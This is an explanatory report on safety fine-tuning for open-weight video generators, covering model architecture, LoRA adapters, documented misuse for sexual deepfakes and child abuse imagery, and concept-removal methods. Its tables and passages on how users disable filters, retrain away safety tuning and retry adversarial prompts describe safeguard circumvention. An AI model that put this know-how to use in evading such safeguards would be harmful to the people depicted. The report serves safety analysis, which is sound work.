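# How well fine-tuning makes open video generators safe against misuse

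## What is an open video generator, and where can safeguards be placed?

A video generator is an AI model that turns a written description, and often a photograph as well, into a short clip. Some companies keep their generators on their own servers and sell access, as ByteDance does with Seedance and Google with Gemini Omni. Others publish the trained parameters, or weights, on download sites called model hosts, such as Hugging Face and CivitAI. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine and alter it. Film studios and research groups like these open-weight models because they can train them on their own footage and pay no fee per clip.

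The same freedom lets people make sexual videos of a classmate or colleague. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images or video of a real person, made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, which is illegal to make or possess whether real or generated. Both existed before AI, but generators have made them much easier to produce.

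Safety fine-tuning is a common safeguard. It is further training, done before release, that is meant to stop the model from producing a kind of content, such as nudity. A company that runs the model on its own server uses this alongside other safeguards, but in an open release it may be the only one left. Users of an open release also have the model file on their own disks and can train it again.

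### From a prompt to a clip

An open video generator has three main components. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A video autoencoder compresses video into a much smaller array of numbers and can expand such an array back into frames. The denoising network, the largest component, produces new arrays for the autoencoder to expand.

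The denoising network makes up most of MAGI-2 Preview, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released in August 2026. The full download is about 307 GB, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026). The denoising network takes up 228 GB of that, the text encoder 56 GB, and a refiner, a second network that works on the denoising network's output, 14 GB. Developers of open models often reuse each other's parts, and Sand.ai took the text encoder from the Qwen family of language models and the video autoencoder from Wan 2.2, an open generator by Alibaba.

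In Wan 2.1, the autoencoder reduces a five-second clip from about 97 million colour values to about 2.1 million numbers. The clip has 81 frames of 832 by 480 pixels, and the autoencoder shrinks it fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width, keeping 16 numbers for each remaining cell. A poor autoencoder degrades everything that comes after it. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?*, an investor's explainer, lists blurry frames, jerky motion and flicker among the results.

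To train the denoising network, the developer takes a compressed clip and mixes it with random noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Here x₀ is the compressed clip, ε is an array of random noise of the same size, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise goes in. The network v receives the mixture xₜ, the value of t, and the encoded caption c. Its task is to estimate the direction that leads from the clip to the noise, which is ε − x₀. The training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

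L = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences, and the average is over many clips, noise samples and values of t. This method is called flow matching. Classic diffusion mixes the clip and the noise on a different schedule, and its network, here written e, estimates the noise itself, so the loss is the average of ‖ e(xₜ, t, c) − ε ‖². The two methods are interchangeable for our purposes.

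Generation runs the process backwards. The software starts from pure noise at t = 1, uses the network to compute the direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until t reaches 0. The autoencoder then expands the result into frames. This usually takes a few dozen steps, but developers can train a model to need fewer. Pika-H3-Flex, a model from October 2026, needs six, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). Because each run starts from fresh noise, the same prompt gives a different clip every time.

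The loss does not distinguish content the developer wants to allow from content they don't. If the training set contains captioned nudity, the network learns to generate nudity in the same way it learns to generate traffic or waves.

One more formula matters, because several safeguards work through it. During training the developer blanks out some captions, so that the network also learns to denoise without a prompt. At generation the software then runs the network twice at each step and combines the answers:

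g = v(xₜ, t, ∅) + w·[ v(xₜ, t, c) − v(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt, g is the direction the software uses, and w is the guidance scale. With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, so clips follow the prompt more closely and vary less. If the software replaces the empty prompt with a description of unwanted content, the formula pushes the clip away from that content. This replacement is the simplest form of generation-time steering, which changes the prompt or the model's internal signals during generation without changing the weights. Whoever runs the software sets w and decides whether to use steering at all.

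### Starting from a photograph

In image-to-video generation, the user supplies a still picture along with the prompt. The autoencoder compresses the picture too, and the network receives it as an additional condition, usually as the opening frame. In the formulas above, c then also includes the picture. The prompt only needs to describe what happens next.

Many current models accept both kinds of request. The documentation for *MAGI-2 Preview* describes generating video from a prompt alone or from a prompt plus a still image. MiniMax's open model H3 takes up to nine reference images, three video clips and three audio clips in one request, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*.

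Image-to-video generation changes who can become a target. A text-to-video model can depict a named person only if they appeared often enough in its training data, which in practice means celebrities, or if someone has trained it on their face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how DreamBooth, a method from September 2022, made this training easy for still-image models, using three to five pictures of a person. An image-to-video model needs one picture and no extra training. A filter for famous names therefore won't block a request that contains only a holiday photo and a description of movement, and deleting famous names from the model doesn't protect private people.

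### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new clips, starting from its already trained weights. A studio may do this to give the model a house style, and a safety team may use the same basic procedure to try to stop the model from generating certain content.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so most hobbyists train an adapter: a small file of extra weights that changes what the model can make. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

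W′ = W + s·B·A

In the attention layers of Wan's 14-billion-parameter model, W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million entries. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 5,120 = 163,840 entries, or 0.6% of the number in W. The number s sets the adapter's strength, and the user can raise it, lower it or set it to zero.

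The text-to-video version of Wan 2.1 at that size has 320 such attention matrices, eight in each of its 40 blocks. An adapter for all of them has about 52 million entries. At two bytes per entry, the file is about 105 MB, compared with 28 GB for the denoising network. So one person can train an adapter and thousands can download it in a minute or two. CivitAI reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on the site in 2024 (cited in Kamachee et al.).

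A small adapter file can do a lot because the base model can already render how bodies move and how light falls on cloth. The adapter only has to redirect those abilities. If a developer ships its safety fine-tuning as a separate adapter, users can leave it out, so the developer has to merge the change into W before release.

### Five places for a safeguard, four kinds of user

A developer can place safeguards at five points. The first is the training data, from which the developer can leave out harmful material. The second is the weights, which the developer can change through safety fine-tuning or concept removal (also called erasure or unlearning). Concept removal alters the weights so that the model no longer depicts a named thing, such as nudity or a given person. The third is the generation process, which steering alters. The fourth is around the model, where a prompt filter blocks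 a request before generation and an output filter blocks a finished video. The fifth is the licence terms, which set out what users may do.

How much protection each safeguard gives depends on what the user can do. The least equipped user types prompts into a hosted service. A more capable one downloads the model and runs it without its filters. A third loads an adapter that somebody else trained, which takes hardly more skill than running the model. A fourth does their own training, which requires data, computing time and some knowledge. The table shows the protection expected against each user, based only on how the safeguards work and not on experiments.

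| Safeguard | Prompts a hosted service | Runs the model without filters | Loads another person's adapter | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Holds if the filtering was thorough | Holds if the filtering was thorough | Fails if the adapter supplies the missing content | User must find data and teach the content |
| Weights | Holds unless a prompt gets round it | Same, with unlimited attempts | Fails if the adapter restores the content | User must pay for some training |
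| Generation process | Holds unless a prompt gets round it | User can switch it off | User can switch it off | User can switch it off |
| Filters | Hold unless a request or video slips past | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Licence terms | Company can close the account | Hard to enforce | Hard to enforce | Hard to enforce |

Two image generators from 2022 show the difference between the first column and the rest. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted service. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI filtered sexual material out of the training data, screened prompts and outputs, blocked celebrity names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case of anyone using it at scale to make such images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights, a licence and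 a filter for sexual content. People who downloaded the model could easily disable the filter, and nobody could effectively enforce the licence. The training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including CSAM, and derivatives of the model became effective tools for making NCII.

This comparison can't show which of OpenAI's layers of safeguards limited misuse, because the two releases differed in nearly all of them. It does show that a filter and a licence alone were no real barrier to misuse once the weights were released.

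Licences have not become a stronger tool since. Arena's *Text to Video* leaderboard, which shows the licence for each entry, lists Alibaba's one open model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that sets no limits on what users generate. Sand.ai chose the same licence for MAGI-2 Preview. MiniMax and Tencent wrote their own community licences, which at least let them set rules.

In practice the four users form a chain. Kamachee and colleagues trace it from a few developers through a few hosts to many modifiers, who specialise the models and upload them again, and finally to the people who run apps built on the results. The person who trains a model therefore determines how much skill everyone downstream needs. If one competent trainer restores a removed ability and shares the adapter, the third column of the table applies to everyone else instead of the fourth.

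Hardware requirements make misuse somewhat harder, though nobody designed them as a safeguard. MAGI-2 Preview needs eight of Nvidia's Hopper data-centre processors, which rules out a gaming computer. But this barrier tends to weaken as developers make models less demanding to run. *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (黄 and 樊, 2026) reports that after MiniMax opened H3, outside developers pruned it, stored its weights at lower precision and cut the number of generation steps.

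### How researchers score a safeguard

Most experiments on sexual content report a nudity rate, the share of generated frames that a detector marks as containing nudity. The rate depends on the detector and its threshold, so rates from papers that use different detectors are hard to compare. It also counts frames, not clips. A model that shows nudity throughout 10 of 100 clips and in none of the others has a nudity rate of 10%, the same as a model that shows nudity for a tenth of every clip.

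For violence, fraud, hate and other categories, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful video. The requests are often adversarial prompts, written or computed to get prohibited content past a safeguard. A person or another AI model judges whether each video is harmful.

A low attack success rate can be misleading when the user runs the model at home. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, the chance is 88% after twenty attempts. A hosted service can detect repeated failures and close the user's account, but this safeguard isn't available for a downloaded model, which runs without an account.

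Both measures also give good scores to a broken model. A generator that produces only grey static, for example, has a nudity rate of zero. Researchers therefore check ordinary quality as well, often with VBench, a 2023 test suite that scores generated video on 16 dimensions. Seven concern the picture itself, including whether the subject stays the same from frame to frame, how smooth the motion is, how much the video flickers, and how the frames look. The other nine concern whether the video matches the prompt, including whether it has the right objects, colours, actions, positions and style. VBench rescales each dimension to a percentage and combines the results into a quality score and a semantic score. It then combines those two scores into a total, giving quality four times the weight of semantics.

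If a safeguard cuts the nudity rate without changing the VBench total, it probably does little damage to everyday use, because VBench's prompts describe everyday scenes. But a model could lose the ability to show a swimmer, a breastfeeding mother or a medical examination with little change in its VBench total.

### The open models of late 2026

For a long time, open video generators were clearly worse than closed ones. As late as June 2026, the best open model had an Elo rating of 976 on the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, while the two leaders had 1,211. The ratings are computed from blind votes between pairs of clips. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 235 points means that voters would prefer the open model's clip about one time in five.

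MiniMax closed most of that gap at the end of July with H3, a 33-billion-parameter model that generates clips of four to 15 seconds with sound. H3 is third on the image-to-video board that the voting site Arena (2026) published on 1 December. Its 1,495 points put it level with Seedance 2.5 and 15 points behind the leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which means voters would prefer H3's clip to the leader's almost half the time. H3 trails by more in text-to-video, with 1,462 points against 1,515 on an Arena board from about September.

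The boards may overstate the quality of the version that people can download, because MiniMax held back two modules, one that produces 2K resolution and another, H3-Context-IR, that turns prompts and reference material into a structured format for the generator. Holding components back is a safeguard of sorts, although MiniMax's motives seem to have been commercial. 黄 and 樊 report, from one unnamed source, that the company had still not decided in mid-July whether to open H3, and that customers had said a closed version would not be competitive. If so, MiniMax had about two weeks to consider the risks specific to an open release.

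Others immediately began re-tuning H3 for speed and control. Re-tuning means training a released model again, whether or not the aim is to undo its safeguards. On 27 August, fal.ai launched H3 Max, which makes five seconds of video in under three seconds. Pika followed in October with Pika-H3-Flex and published its weights too.

Scores from different leaderboards can't be compared, so the table below gives each model's distance from H3 on a board that lists both. Three of the boards are from Artificial Analysis: *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* for text-to-video, the silent-clip ratings in *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, and an August 2026 snapshot of *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. For the two oldest models, the table instead gives the rank on Arena's image-to-video board.

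| Open model | Developer | Distance from MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pika-H3-Flex | Pika | 35 points behind (text-to-video) |
| Cosmos 3 (best version) | Nvidia | 81 points behind (image-to-video, silent) |
| MAGI-2 Preview | Sand.ai | 84 points behind (image-to-video) |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | Lightricks | 220 points behind (text-to-video) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Tencent | 43rd of 51, H3 being 3rd |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba | 46th of 51, H3 being 3rd |

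Nvidia designed Cosmos 3 for robotics and self-driving research, where developers need simulated scenes that respond to actions (gen-ai.news, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, 2026). Lightricks built LTX-2.5 for film production. It can edit real footage as well as generate new scenes, and users can fine-tune it and run it on their own hardware (gen-ai.news, *LTX-2.5*, 2026).

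A low-ranked model can still matter for misuse. Wan was the family most associated with sexual content in late 2025, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Wan's developer, Alibaba, seems to have moved away from releasing its best models openly, since Arena's text-to-video board lists four proprietary Alibaba models, all rated above its open one.

The next major open video generator may come from Sand.ai. The company launched the full MAGI-2 on 24 November 2026 and wrote in *MAGI-2* (2026) that open-source releases would follow "soon". The model has 480 billion parameters, of which about 28 billion are active at a time. Zhang (2026), in *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2*, reports that it ranked first in the world for image-to-video at launch, ahead of Seedance 2.5. As of early December, the full model's weights do not appear to be out. Sand.ai offers the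 August model, about a quarter of the size, for download in its *MAGI-2-preview* repository.

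## What misuse of open video generators is on record?

There is no central record of what people make with downloaded video models. A hosted service can log every request, but a copy of Wan on a home computer sends no logs to Alibaba, its developer. Researchers have to rely on forum posts, files on model hosts, material that hotlines find, and news reports of incidents, few of which identify the generator.

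### Ten model families on Reddit and CivitAI

In December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues published the most detailed count so far, revised in January 2026, to find out which open video generators people disproportionately use for sexual content. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and found ten families. A family covers every version and derivative of a model, so Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2 and repackaged copies all count as Wan 2.x.

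They then searched for each family by name. On Reddit, they searched three forums devoted to sexual AI content and three general forums about AI pictures and video, all with more than 100,000 members. On CivitAI, they counted models with the site's adult filter on and off, and treated the difference as the number of sexual models. They added results from a site that archives CivitAI's models. They also counted videos on CivitAI, using explicit search terms for the sexual ones and the adult filter for the rest.

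For each family, they divided its share of the sexual hits by its share of the other hits. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 2 means the family's share of the sexual hits is twice its share of the others. Each table cell gives the sexual share, then the other share, then the ratio in brackets.

| Model family | Reddit hits | CivitAI models | CivitAI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
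| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% (2.54) | 62.0% / 41.2% (1.50) | 94.1% / 90.6% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% (1.90) | 7.8% / 8.8% (0.89) | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% (0.70) | 15.9% / 23.7% (0.67) | 4.9% / 3.3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% (0.04) | 5.9% / 2.5% (2.33) | 1.0% / 6.1% (0.17) |
| SeedVR2 | 0% / 4.7% (0.00) | 0.1% / 0.2% (0.82) | no data |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% / 7.9% (0.08) | 0.7% / 0.8% (0.85) | 0.02% / 0.04% (0.61) |
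| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.3% / 7.7% (0.30) | 4.0% / 5.6% (0.71) | no data |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.7% / 10.1% (0.46) | no data | no data |
| Cosmos | 0.1% / 6.0% (0.01) | 3.0% / 3.7% (0.83) | no data |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4.4% (0.05) | 0.7% / 13.6% (0.05) | no data |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people disproportionately use four of the families for sexual content: Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. The evidence is much stronger for Wan than for the other three, because only Wan is over-represented on all three measures. LTX-Video has a high ratio among CivitAI models but barely appears in sexual posts on Reddit or sexual videos on CivitAI. Its average ratio is 0.85 and HunyuanVideo's is 0.95, so both are slightly under-represented on average.

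Even for Wan, the three measures aren't equally informative. Wan accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on CivitAI, but it also accounts for 91% of the non-sexual ones, so most of that 94% reflects its popularity. The ratio of the two shares is 1.04, and it couldn't have been much higher, because a family with 91% of the non-sexual videos can't exceed 1.10. Wan is still slightly overrepresented among sexual videos, since all the other families together account for 9.4% of the non-sexual videos but only 5.9% of the sexual ones.

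The Reddit ratio of 2.54 is the most striking of the three and probably the least reliable. A hit is any post that mentions the model, whether it is a video, a question or a complaint. r/StableDiffusion, one of the general forums, is technical, and its users discuss nearly every open release, including models that few other people care about. Some model names are also ordinary words, so a search for "Cosmos" on an AI art forum may well return pictures of galaxies. Both effects add hits for the other model families, which lowers Wan's share of the non-sexual hits and raises its ratio.

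The count of CivitAI models seems the best evidence of the three, because somebody had to train or adapt each model and then upload it. Wan accounts for 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the rest. This supports the modest claim that, in late 2025, people who built sexual video models chose Wan more often than its general popularity would predict.

None of these figures directly measures non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Searching for NCII raises legal and ethical problems, so Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content in general tracks its use for NCII. They note that this assumption is flawed because some sexual AI video is cartoon-style and depicts nobody real, though they didn't find that any of the ten model families was used disproportionately for such video. The lack of data on consent is a larger gap. CivitAI had banned models of real people in May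 2025, several months before the count, so its rules already excluded the most obvious tools for making NCII when the figures were collected.

The proxy is better evidence of what a model can do than of how much misuse occurs. A model that can animate an invented naked person can probably do the same with a photograph of a real one if it has an image-to-video feature, as most of these models do. But the counts would be the same whether 2% or 50% of Wan's sexual output depicted real people.

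### The first days of Wan 2.1

Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reports that hobbyists who make AI pornography began using it within about 24 hours and shared dozens of short clips.

404 Media also looked at a Telegram channel for non-consensual sexual imagery of real people. HunyuanVideo, which Tencent had released in December, was already popular there. The day after Wan's release, one member said it handled complicated motion better than HunyuanVideo and noted that the first adapter made for Wan was sexual.

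In the Telegram channel, people whose stated purpose was NCII were choosing between two named open models and discussing their technical merits, so this evidence doesn't rely on a proxy. However, the clips that 404 Media describes came from the hobbyists. The Telegram members were expressing interest, which is weaker evidence than finished videos, and the story doesn't establish how many of them went on to use Wan.

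If someone could train a working sexual adapter for Wan in a day, the model most likely had much of the ability already. That would mean whatever Alibaba did about sexual content before release left little for the adapter to undo.

### Videos of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. In January 2026 it reported a 26,362% rise in AI videos of child sexual abuse, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels*, 2026). It later revised the 2025 figure to 3,443 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026).

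A percentage on a base of 13 says little about the pace of growth. Half-year figures are more useful. The Japan Times reported that the IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of 2025, against two a year earlier. Subtraction then gives these approximate counts:

| Period | AI videos of child sexual abuse |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 2 |
| Second half of 2024 | 11 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,286 |
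| Second half of 2025 | about 2,160 |

The number of videos made a very large jump around the start of 2025, then grew by about two-thirds in the next six months. The jump coincides with the release of HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, but also with rapid improvement in closed generators, and the IWF's January release doesn't break the videos down by tool.

UK law sorts such material into three categories by severity. Category A, the most extreme, accounted for 65% of the AI videos, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos that the IWF saw in 2025.

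These are counts of what analysts found, so they would rise if the analysts searched in more productive places, even if offenders made no more than before. Independent evidence from Stop It Now, a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, suggests that part of the growth is real. The helpline told the IWF that the number of callers who described using AI to view or create such images had doubled in a year. That is much smaller than a 265-fold increase, though the callers are an unusual group and the helpline's figure covers images rather than videos.

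A later IWF count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as criminal in the first half of 2026. In all of 2025 it assessed 4,586 as criminal, about 1% of the abuse images it recorded that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. At the first-half rate, 2026 would end with nearly three times as many AI images as 2025. The IWF does not seem to have published a video count for 2026 yet.

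InternetUA also gives figures from Report Remove, a British service through which children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. By early October 2026, it had received 420 reports from children about images they believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

The IWF has said more about tools in general than about the tools behind particular videos. In 2024, IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* stated that free, open-source software appeared to be behind many of the deepfake videos its analysts saw. Many of those were existing videos with a child's face added, so the software wasn't a video generator in this report's sense. More recently, the IWF has described offenders training models on images of known victims, and subscription sites that offer customers a choice of such models. No lawful hosted service would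 run that training, so whoever does it almost certainly has their own copy of a model's weights. This is the strongest link in the IWF's material between abuse imagery and open models, though it mostly concerns still images.

### Disinformation and fraud

Many incidents of political and commercial deception are on record, but there is very little information about the tools used. Most of the examples below come from Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection and publishes a weekly list of cases.

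In early June 2026, Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) led with a video in which the football manager José Mourinho appeared to endorse Florentino Pérez in Real Madrid's presidential election. Mourinho had not endorsed him. Two weeks earlier, Resemble AI had covered an investigation into overseas operators who used AI video to show Britain as a country in decline. They apparently did it for money, since Facebook and Instagram pay for views.

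*Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a similar business on TikTok. Its operators took real recordings of arrests, apparently from reality television, and altered them so that police officers seemed to kiss and grope the people in handcuffs. They put the fake part first to hook viewers and followed it with the genuine footage. These clips are both disinformation about the police and sexual imagery of real people, which shows how much the usual categories of misuse overlap.

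In the best-known fraud of 2025, a French woman lost $850,000 over 18 months to somebody posing as Brad Pitt. Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025) cites the case in a passage about romance scammers who use AI-generated video calls.

Nobody appears to have identified the generator in any of these four cases, so whether it was open is unknown. A hosted service could have made the clips too, since its filter would find nothing to block in a clip of a shabby high street. For the same reason, concept removal has little to remove here. In audio fraud, where investigators do sometimes trace the tool, the evidence points to a closed service. *Deepfake Threat Report*, a summary of Resemble AI's 2025 figures by the trade site Manufacturing.net, says that the tool attributions mostly linked ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, with audio fraud.

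Election deepfakes seem to appear in the news less often than the attention they get might suggest. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Surfshark counted 235 incidents across 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States, with the earliest in 2020. The count covers incidents that journalists wrote about and doesn't measure how many voters each one reached, which can range from almost none to millions.

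### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

The largest documented episode of sexual deepfakes involved a closed system, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on its own servers. Unlike most operators of closed generators, xAI deliberately allowed its video tool, Grok Imagine, to produce sexual content. In late December 2025, users began to use Grok's image editing feature on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of real people.

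Estimates of the volume differ. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Riverfront Times reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million in 11 days. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, which is higher than the cited peak, so the two figures can't both be right unless they count different things. Both estimates are very large, and most of the material seems to have been still pictures.

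Because xAI kept its weights closed, it could change the service for everybody at once, which Alibaba can't do with Wan. xAI promised improvements, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June still found sexualised deepfakes on the platform.

Kamachee and colleagues also included Grok Imagine in their Reddit count. They searched for it in November 2025, before the winter's events, and it made up 12.7% of the sexual hits. They give it a ratio of 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, and take this as a sign that people used the open models more disproportionately for sexual content. But their main table gives ratios of 2.54 for Wan and 1.90 for Stable Video Diffusion. Both are 1.83 times the figures in the Grok comparison, which suggests that they divided raw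 numbers of hits for the comparison and shares for the table. If so, Grok's ratio on the table's scale is about 1.05, which is still far below Wan's but above HunyuanVideo's 0.70 and those of most other open models.

### Counting incidents

In August 2026 Resemble AI published a count of deepfake incidents for the first half of the year. Researchers found 821 incidents in 1,760 news reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. Begeek's *Grok* (2026) reports that 137 of these involved non-consensual sexual imagery.

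Grok's widely reported 87% is a share of files, and only of files that researchers could both count and trace to a tool. Tom's Guide's headline instead links Grok to most of the 821 attacks. Riverfront Times gives a total of roughly 3.46 million files, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million images is 87% of that. Nearly all of Grok's share therefore seems to come from one event and one estimate of its size, and it is almost no evidence of which tools were used in the other incidents.

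Incident counts are an unreliable measure of growth. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) reports 1,567 incidents in 2025, so 821 in half a year is an annual rate about 5% higher. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that IdentifAI, another detection company, counted 3,165 in March 2026 alone, almost four times Resemble AI's six-month total. Both companies sell protection against deepfakes, and their counts are hard to interpret without knowing how each defines an incident.

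### Are open weights the cause?

Open weights are a cause of this misuse if there would have been less of it had Alibaba, Tencent and others kept their models on their own servers. The case is strongest for child sexual abuse material, because training a model on a particular victim requires weights that the offender controls. It is fairly strong for sexual videos of adults in the communities that 404 Media observed, where members used or discussed open models by name. There is no real evidence either way for disinformation.

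The Grok case shows that closed weights alone do not prevent misuse, and it is sometimes taken as proof that openness doesn't matter. But it is a poor guide to how much misuse involves open models compared with closed ones, because Grok's output was much easier to count. Grok posted many of its pictures publicly on X, where anyone could collect a sample. Someone who runs Wan at home may send a video to one classmate or keep it, and in either case researchers have nothing to find.

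Many reports also name the app but not the model it uses. *How Deepfakes Have Become a Safety Threat* (K, 2026) summarises a study from National Law University Delhi that lists Grok and "nudify" tools among the reasons such imagery is easy to make. Apps of this kind are often built on open models, so an investigator who identifies only the app would miss the open model.

Openness and weak safeguards have also tended to go together, which is a bigger difficulty for judging fine-tuning. Wan was open and, judging by its first day, poorly protected. Grok was closed and permissive by choice, while DALL-E 2 was closed, carefully protected and hardly misused. The most useful evidence would come from a popular open video generator with strong safeguards, but there is no clear example. The nearest comparison, between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, concerns still images and a change in training data rather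 than fine-tuning.

Kamachee and colleagues say that developers disclose too little about their safeguards for them to directly analyse how those safeguards relate to later harm. Among the ten families, Nvidia's Cosmos comes closest to a test case, since Nvidia reported more about its safeguards than the other developers did. Cosmos hardly appears in the sexual forums on Reddit, but it is a robotics model, so people who wanted sexual videos had little reason to choose it. Among CivitAI models, which people have already adapted, its ratio is 0.83, about the same as for several families whose developers reported no safeguards in the weights.

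## How is a video model trained to stop producing a kind of content?

If a video generator can produce nudity, its developer can try to remove that ability in two ways. The developer can teach the model broadly which videos people find acceptable, as chatbot developers do, or train it to stop producing one specific concept. Nearly all published safety work on video models uses the second method, called concept removal. Both methods start from the finished weights, because retraining a large generator on cleaner data costs far more.

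### Training on human preferences

Chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

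Video developers use the same methods, but mostly to improve quality. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists video rewards for smooth motion, consistency, appearance, physics and matching the prompt. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers do to a model after its main training run, lists safety as both an aim of that work and an open challenge.

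The clearest trial on a video generator is *SafeSora* (2024). It trained a reward model on human judgements of how helpful and how harmless generated videos were. The researchers then fine-tuned VideoCrafter2, an early open generator, on the videos that the reward model scored highest for each prompt. They also used a language model to tone down harmful prompts before generation, then paired the resulting milder videos with the original prompts. The same reward model graded the fine-tuned generator, so a good grade could partly reflect the reward model's own mistakes. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial on Wan or HunyuanVideo.

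*VPO* (2025) uses preference training to improve safety, but it trains the language model that rewrites a user's prompt before generation rather than the video generator. This can help a hosted service, but anyone who downloads the generator can give it the raw prompt.

Computing time is probably one reason for the lack of trials, because preference training needs many generated clips. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) reports that the open model CogVideoX takes 550 seconds to generate a single 720p clip on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, ten thousand clips would take about 1,500 processor-hours. Images take much less computing time, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn sexual prompts into safe pictures.

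### T2VUnlearning step by step

*T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, May 2025) adapts ESD, a 2023 method for still images, to video models. It uses what the model has already learned about a concept to steer the model away from that concept. The paper tests this on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, and most later work on concept removal in video uses this method as a point of comparison.

Let c be the concept, say nudity. The aim is a new model that generates a clip x with probability

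P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P(x) is the original model's probability of generating the clip, P(c | x) is the probability that the clip shows the concept, and η sets how strongly the concept is suppressed. As a hypothetical example, if one clip has a 90% probability of showing nudity and another has a 10% probability, setting η = 3 should increase the second clip's frequency relative to the first by a factor of 9³ = 729.

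Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a video, but the network already outputs something equivalent. By Bayes' theorem, P(c | x) equals P(x | c)·P(c) / P(x). If one takes logarithms and asks how each term changes as the clip changes, P(c) drops out, and what remains is the difference between the model's behaviour with the prompt c and without it. The network's two predictions supply that difference, up to a known conversion. The aim then becomes a training target:

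v_target = v(xₜ, t, ∅) − η·[ v(xₜ, t, c) − v(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

This is the guidance formula from the first section with w = −η, so the target reverses what the prompt adds. The loss is the squared distance between the target and the new model's prediction for the prompt c:

L_unlearn = average of ‖ v′(xₜ, t, c) − v_target ‖²

The original model v stays frozen, and v′ is the copy in training.

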